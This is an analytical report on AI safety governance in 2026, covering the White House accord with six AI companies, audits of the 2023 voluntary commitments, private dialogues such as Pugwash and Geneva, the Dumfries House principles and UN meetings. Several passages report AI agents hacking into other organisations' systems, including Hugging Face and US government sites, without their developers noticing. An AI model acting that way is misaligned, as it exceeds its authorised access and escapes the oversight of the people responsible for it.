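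The timetable may be the hardest part. In a letter Burnham had asked it to publish, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was highly uncertain about the pace of progress, but that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham told the MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He conceded that safety measures could not wait for the summit, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*. Carney thinks it will be clear within six months whether the main AI powers can agree on safety measures. The leaders are due in Manchester almost half a year after that.

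Britain has set itself an earlier deadline, with its AI Security Institute due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that signed the Paris Call but have no testing body. Although Britain did not sign, much of the common evaluation framework that the signatories promised may therefore draw on British work.

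## The White House and six companies, 2026

US officials and AI developers held three closed meetings in 2026. On 4 August they discussed a government review of new models before release, but the government kept the details of the plan private. On 29 September, before the United States declined to sign the Paris Call in November, President Trump signed his own AI safety text with six American companies at the White House. This meeting drew more attention than the other two, and the government published the text. On 3 December officials and developers set dates for carrying out the September accord, and the government issued a statement afterwards.

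### A review with private rules

In the month before the August meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models, and some members of Congress wanted the government to have a kill switch. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), officials met executives from firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government might review frontier models before launch. Companies would voluntarily give the government access at least 30 days before a public release. The arrangement would reportedly apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

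Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped the framework would have "defined criteria, timelines, and a process" for releasing models safely and quickly. The public did not see any such criteria, though the companies may have received them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

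The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But it could publish the conditions that trigger a review without publishing the tests. Before the government sees a new model, the company has to judge whether the model meets those conditions. If its staff decide that the model falls just below the threshold and the company releases it, outsiders who don't know the threshold cannot tell whether the company complied, made a mistake or dodged the review.

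### An accord drafted by a signatory

*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the September meeting was a nearly two-hour lunch with almost two dozen technology executives. Six of them signed the accord with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

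News reports give the document different names because it has a title and a subtitle. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full name as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses only the subtitle, so a reader could easily think it refers to a separate agreement.

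This time Zuckerberg, a guest, wrote the first draft rather than the host. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who had sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, while Huang gathered support. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. All these sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations reached the same conclusion.

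Each signatory's company is to put four layers of control in place:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
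3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It oversees the other three layers, receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The government has no role in any of the four layers, even though the August talks were about government access to models.

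The text is also ambiguous about how firmly the companies have committed themselves. Eastland points out that it recommends what companies "should" do. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing line in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that dropped its auditor could therefore dispute that it had broken a commitment.

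Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Google and Meta may have declined to sign the Call partly because it requires developers to report publicly on their models' risks, which the accord does not.

### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The phrase "morally binding" has no legal effect. Congress did not pass the accord, no agency issued it as a rule, and Eastland says it carries no legal weight. A court would struggle to enforce it even as a contract, since the text does not define how "robust" a control must be or what anyone owes if a company fails to provide one. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be, according to Görgen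 (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

Trump's signature does not change this. The same day, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Unlike that order, the accord gives no instructions to officials who work for him, so an official who discovers that a company has no auditor cannot use the accord to demand one.

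A broken promise can still cause legal trouble indirectly. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against firms that broke their published privacy policies. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could pursue it. Investors could sue on similar grounds if the claim had misled them. However, Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA.

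### The December dates and who sees the results

Trump said in September that he was considering a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX now represented xAI, which it owns. The White House then announced several deadlines (CNA, 2026).

| Milestone | Deadline | Wording in the White House statement | Who sees the result |
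|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Companies "agreed to" do it | The board committee |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Companies "agreed to" do it | The board committee |
| Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Companies "agreed to" do it | Apparently the public, since they are to announce it |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Companies "will aim to" do it | Nobody outside the company, as far as the statement shows |
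| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Companies "committed to" it | Nobody outside the company, as far as the statement shows |

The plan for technical controls will be the easiest item for outsiders to check. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the statement at greater length and describes the plan as "a roadmap and timeline", so it should include further dates. The other milestones show only that something exists, not how good it is. An auditor hired on 31 December has one month before the board committee is due to meet, and the minimum standards may not take effect until the day of that meeting. The committees' first reviews will therefore probably cover whether the company has set up the four layers, rather than whether they work.

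The companies signed the September accord, but the December dates come from a White House readout. The companies would have had reason to object publicly if it had misrepresented them. According to the readout, officials and companies also "reiterated the government's assessment" of recent AI discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects digital messages and payments, and agreed that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same small group was therefore setting the companies' deadlines and reassuring the public about their models' discoveries, without publishing the evidence for either.

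Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to enter outside systems. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which tells the company to fix it. Under the accord, nobody has to inform the government, the other five companies or the people whose systems the agents might enter. If the company delays the fix until after a product launch, outsiders will probably learn of the weakness only from a leak or another break-in.

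The four layers resemble the system for auditing large American companies' accounts, which also has internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board committee. But a listed company's external auditor publishes an opinion, follows common standards and answers to a regulator. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Independent directors are also a limited check. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

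### The commitments of July 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make safety pledges. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Of the six companies that signed with Trump, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

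The 2023 text contained eight commitments. Companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about dangers with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and to publish their models' capabilities and limits. The other two commitments were to research social harms and to use AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

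In July the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals could have released a new model that they didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

The 2023 commitments were broader than the 2026 accord and more open, because they promised public reports and information for governments. The accord adds external auditors of the controls themselves and requires a named body in each company to respond to the auditors' findings. The companies also received deadlines within ten weeks of signing, whereas the 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring compliance.

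In November 2024, after Trump's election, a reporter asked all 16 companies that had made voluntary AI commitments under Biden whether they would keep them. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments.

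### How well the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

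The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and those that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, perhaps because the commitments better suited the first group's ordinary business. The table gives percentage scores for the five companies that also signed the 2026 accord.

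| Company | All indicators | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Security of weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Google | 77 | 67 | 75 | 33 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 75 | 0 | 71 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 67 | 25 | 0 | 86 |

The security of model weights was the weakest area overall. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, only because Palantir scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute test their models.

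A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A developer that guarded its weights very well but said nothing about it, for fear of helping thieves, would score zero, while a careless rival with a well-written security policy could score a point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that at least one company had disclosed something under each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

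The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produced either. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a forum on shared standards because they had joined the same government consortium. The study also cannot show what the commitments changed, since it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. It is best read as a measure of how much the public could learn about compliance 17 months after the first promises, which was about half of what it would need.

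For future commitments, Wang and colleagues recommend stating what evidence would count as success, fitting the duties to each company's business and letting the public verify the results. The 2026 accord does little of this. It applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, as to OpenAI, and a committee of each company's board decides whether that company has complied. Companies can judge themselves too leniently. Meta, for example, claimed to have met its 2023 commitment on information sharing partly by publishing material about its models. The researchers did not count this material because the commitment concerned information that was not already public.

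### A fast route to controls, or self-regulation with approval

Supporters can point first to the accord's speed. The companies agreed on a text about a week after Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson, while Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A law might have been stronger, but none was close to passing. The signatories left room for one by agreeing in the accord that "it may make sense to codify" the four layers later.

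The external auditor is the best evidence for this reading. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and the administration distrusted many evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Trump nevertheless endorsed independent assessment, and his officials then gave the companies a date for hiring an auditor. The controls also address a failure that had alarmed people that summer, when models hacked into other organisations' systems. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

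Critics reply that the companies had already promised much of this. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of the measures were already in place in some form. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, concluded that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

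The critics' strongest evidence is OpenAI's recent record. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company had staff who saw the problem, as the second layer requires, but they could not make the executives act. An independent board committee might have listened to them, but it would have faced the same pressure to release a product on time, and no outsider would have known what it decided.

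According to Görgen, OpenAI did not notice when its agents entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions. This supports the decision to bring in outsiders, who can find what a company misses. But an auditor under the accord would send its findings only to OpenAI's board, and Transluce was not working under such an arrangement.

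On the evidence so far, the critics describe the accord more accurately. A signatory wrote the first draft, the companies will judge their own compliance, and nobody outside them has a right to the results. The supporters' case depends on what the auditors will be able to do. The companies could strengthen that case without a new law by naming their auditors and publishing a summary of each assessment. They could also agree a common minimum standard at their regular meetings, if competition law allows. Since July, three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have been planning a separate body to set standards for frontier AI, including rules for reporting incidents. Altman told his employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

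## Talks hosted by private bodies

AI developers also take part in closed talks that no government hosts. A foundation or a mediation firm can invite people who could not easily meet at an event hosted by a government, though it cannot make them keep their promises. Cold War scientists held similar meetings from the 1950s, and historians still disagree about how much they achieved.

### The Pugwash conferences

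In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a manifesto two years earlier, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The scientists came as individuals and talked in private. The conferences became a regular event but were never wholly separate from governments. Soviet participants needed official permission to travel, and some of the Americans advised the US government. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, attended the Moscow conference of late 1960 shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

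Historians can trace a few ideas from these conferences to governments. In London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record underground explosions without foreign staff. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Khrushchev said he could accept three such stations on Soviet soil and offered two or three inspections a year. The stations never became part of a treaty, because the negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the agreement the following July.

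Pugwash also led to a back channel during the Vietnam War. After members met in Paris in June 1967, two Frenchmen travelled to Hanoi, the biologist Herbert Marcovitch and Ho Chi Minh's old friend Raymond Aubrac. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, passed American proposals to North Vietnam through them. American government records document the exchange, which ended in October without an agreement.

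Supporters of Pugwash credit it with helping to bring about the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and the ABM Treaty. The claim is most plausible for the ABM Treaty. From 1964 American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders at first rejected the argument, but by the time SALT began they wanted to limit defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy. But Soviet leaders were also disappointed with their own defence system and worried about the American one, so they might have changed their minds anyway. Pugwash's share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize reflects its reputation and does not show that it influenced any treaty.

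### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The public learned of the meetings only in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported them, citing several people who knew about the talks. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation, convened the meetings. It specialises in mediation in conflict regions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

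The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, DailyAI reported. The headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* is misleading, since the reports name no Chinese company that attended. The absence of Chinese companies limited what the talks could achieve. An Anthropic employee could take a proposed safety test back to colleagues who train models, while a Tsinghua professor could take it to Chinese officials but could not say whether Baidu would run it.

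One participant, whom the Financial Times did not name, thought international safety standards were impossible unless these particular groups agreed. "If they agree, it makes it much easier to bring the others along," the participant said. That was optimistic, because the group did not include Google DeepMind or any of China's largest developers.

The meetings were kept from the public, but White House, British and Chinese officials knew about them, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Il Sole 24 Ore also reported that governments had been informed. Both outlets were summarising the Financial Times, so they do not confirm each other. If the report is right, the companies had some protection against the charge of dealing with China without Washington's knowledge while the American government was tightening controls on chip exports. Officials could also learn what had happened at the meetings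 without having to answer for holding them.

Much less is known about what reached governments afterwards. DailyAI described discussions of technical cooperation and policy proposals that could "potentially" feed into a UN Security Council meeting and the Bletchley summit. Within weeks of the October meeting, China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and Biden and Xi had agreed to the official talks held in Geneva in May 2024. The timing is consistent with the private talks having prepared the way, but nobody appears to have traced a specific proposal from the Shaikh Group's meetings into a government text, as historians can with the automatic stations of 1962.

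### Scientists who publish what they agree

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, another series that began in October 2023, has left a clearer record. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Tsinghua computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the series. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house owned by the Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) apparently refers to this meeting when it lists a discussion with Berkeley and Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit.

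The scientists talk in private but end each meeting with a statement that participants sign by name. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they asked states to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body to coordinate those authorities. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

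A signed statement shows that prominent Chinese and Western scientists accept the same wording, which the Geneva meetings could not show. But Chinese and American signatories have to consider how their governments will read the text, so it probably avoids subjects on which they spoke more freely in the room. A professor's signature also does not commit any AI laboratory to act. The Geneva participants worked for companies that could have acted on an agreement, but as far as outsiders know, they did not write one.

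### Ten principles from Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III gathered company executives, officials and others at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation, to try to produce a text for publication. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) cited a Politico report that about 30 AI leaders had been invited, while Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* put attendance at around 60. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

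The King is a head of state and was a private host only in that he does not govern or speak for ministers. A royal official had said the King would listen rather than give his views, but he opened the meeting by asking whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reported that Huang, by contrast, said in his own speech that it was up to each company to develop AI safely and to hold back products that were not safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a coordinated slowdown.

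The Ditchley Foundation then worked on a text in confidential discussions with participants, and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, eleven weeks after the meeting. Several are broad enough that both Huang and Amodei could accept them. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles treat AI as vital to human progress, recommend caution with the most advanced systems and call for a fair division of benefits and burdens.

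Other passages are sharper, including one that reads, "Technical power confers no right to govern." Under another, quoted by The National, developers and deployers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a hospital used a model to sort emergency patients and the model sent a dying man home, both the hospital and the developer would bear some responsibility. The quoted sentence does not specify how much each should pay or whether they should have foreseen the mistake.

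Another principle requires that humans make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and that the human decision be more than a formality. This is stricter than anything the American and Chinese governments have published about human involvement in military AI. A private text can be this strict partly because armies don't have to follow it.

The document reserves three red lines for international agreement: biological weapons, AI that replicates on its own, and attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards would be held accountable. All three overlap with the red lines that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. Ditchley took part in both series, and Russell welcomed the new principles, so the scientists'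 list may have influenced this one. But the same dangers appear in company frameworks and government reports, and we would need the confidential drafts to trace the wording.

### Whether the companies signed

Press reports differ on how far the companies committed to the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* says the firms agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says the companies helped to draft the text but none has formally signed it. It also reports that royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies showed voluntary support by taking part in the drafting and attending the reception.

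Freedom Bunker is a minor outlet, but the organisers' own accounts support it. The Ditchley Foundation refers to "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon who contributed to the principles, but does not list any signatories. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, thanks contributors on behalf of the King's Foundation and does not mention signatures. If six of the world's largest technology companies had signed, the organisers would almost certainly have announced it. The most likely explanation is that some reporters used "signed" loosely for companies that had expressed support.

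Each company's level of support for the text is harder to establish. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said in Ditchley's announcement that "we welcome" the principles, which comes close to an endorsement by the company. Hassabis praised them too, but he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, so his praise is weaker evidence of Google's support than it once would have been. Huang did not attend the palace reception, and Anthropic sent its regional policy leader, Liam Booth-Smith. Attendance is weak evidence that a company has accepted a duty, especially since the guests also included the Vatican's ambassador and the inventor of the World Wide Web.

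The principles therefore most resemble a chair's summary, although the companies had more say over the wording than summit guests usually do. No company signed them, so a company that later ignored a principle would not be breaking a signed commitment.

### What a private host can and cannot do

The royal invitation helped to bring competitors together. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that a visit to Buckingham Palace carries a certain prestige, and that Britain has a voice in AI but does not lead the field as the United States and China do (Gulf News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*). The Shaikh Group lacked that prestige, but it had no AI industry or export controls of its own to defend.

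Private hosts can also spare governments an awkward precedent. Rishi Sunak's invitation to China before the Bletchley summit had divided his party. A Chinese representative could attend the Dumfries House meeting without an invitation from a British minister and without Beijing agreeing to join official talks. If such a meeting goes badly, each government can deny that anyone spoke for it. Each can also deny that it agreed to anything, which weakens a meeting that goes well.

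The Dumfries House Principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and Ditchley has promised only to keep supporting international efforts with its partners. If an AI company released a model without the rigorous testing that the principles recommend, Ditchley could criticise the company or not invite it to the next meeting, but could not demand the test results. A treaty can give its parties a place to raise complaints after signing, as the ABM Treaty did with the Standing Consultative Commission.

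Outsiders also have little record of the drafting. The King said he had heard of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but nobody has published what the participants disagreed about or which proposals they dropped. In the chemical weapons talks, by contrast, anyone could read the brackets in each year's rolling text. A reader of the ten principles cannot tell whether a company blocked a stronger clause on testing or no one proposed one.

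Any influence on governments will most likely come through the British officials who took part. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, attended the launch, and the head of his AI taskforce, Ollie Ilott, was among the guests. Burnham's four guardrails for next year's G20 summit cover human control and misuse in general terms but do not name self-replicating AI or biological weapons. If the Manchester Compact includes either as a red line, the Dumfries House text will be one possible source, but British officials will by then have heard the same proposal from scientists, companies and their own AI Security Institute.

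## Open meetings at the United Nations

AI developers also spoke to governments in public at two United Nations meetings in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council in New York. Two months later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Outsiders know far more about who said what at these meetings than about the lunch at Évian. But not everyone who can watch such a meeting can take part in it. A seat at the Security Council depends on membership or an invitation, and in Bridgetown the hosts issued the closing text in their own name.

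### On the record at the Security Council

France convened the September meeting as that month's Council president, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Four guests briefed the 15 members: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The table gives their main requests, as listed in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

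| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways to verify them; common tests; notice of incidents that matter to global security |
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident; a shared reporting mechanism; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
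| Delangue | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, such as mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did; more use of open-source tools |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. The American and Chinese incident channel was announced two days later, but the two governments had already discussed it in closed talks, so it did not originate at the Council.

Amodei told the Council that "we will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each release is safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Anthropic still decides how much is necessary, and it had already weakened an earlier pledge to pause unilaterally. But critics can quote the promise against him because he made it on the record, unlike the participants who discussed a pause at Bletchley.

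With American and Chinese diplomats listening, Delangue said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This was awkward to say in public, but as the victim of the attack, he had little to lose. A company that had to admit its own failure would probably have been more guarded.

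Governments kept to their positions on regulating AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Barrot wanted an international framework, while Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, argued that governments should not rely on the industry to keep people safe. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected "a global regulatory scheme", as Trump had done the day before. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments, which would exclude companies.

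The speakers had little reason to move from these positions, since the Council does not appear to have been negotiating a text. Even the developers' requests were partly known in advance, because an OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before what Altman would ask for (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN*).

### A call from twenty countries

Two days before the Council met, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their own text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the leaders who signed it govern middle-sized or small states, including Canada, Kenya, Singapore, Iceland and Moldova, but Germany's chancellor also signed.

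Press reports differ on how many countries took part. *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026) gives 22, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on it.

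The Call for Control makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
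3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors can enter nuclear plants because states have accepted inspections in binding agreements. The Call for Control is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The "mandatory" tests are voluntary until a government requires them by law.

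The signatories have little direct control over frontier development. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries, signatories or not, share the remaining tenth. They can still regulate what developers sell to their citizens, and the EU's market is large enough for its rules to matter.

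The appeal also drew criticism in the sponsors' own region. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said that it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to make developers liable (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). His objection applies equally to voluntary texts from closed meetings.

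Support for the Call for Control had grown from 20 to 32 states by 20 November, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues.

### The Bridgetown summit

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the summit on 23 November. Global Issues estimated beforehand that about 150 people would take part, in person and online, while Berliner Zeitung put the number at more than 250. They may have differed in how they counted people who joined by video. If the lower figure is right, this open summit was about the size of the one at Bletchley Park.

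The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. They also expected Chinese experts, and the United States was to send a senior diplomat. The hosts kept military uses of AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an outcome. Those choices probably made it easier to attend, since diplomats need few instructions from their governments when they won't be asked to sign anything.

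The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, whose main request is a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in advance that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

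The call is also for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Guterres has proposed a fund for this, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the declaration names no donors.

News reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do by the deadline. allAfrica quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions" on the framework. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing the news agency AFP, quotes him as asking them to develop it within the next year. Governments that held a single meeting by November 2027 would satisfy the first request but not the second.

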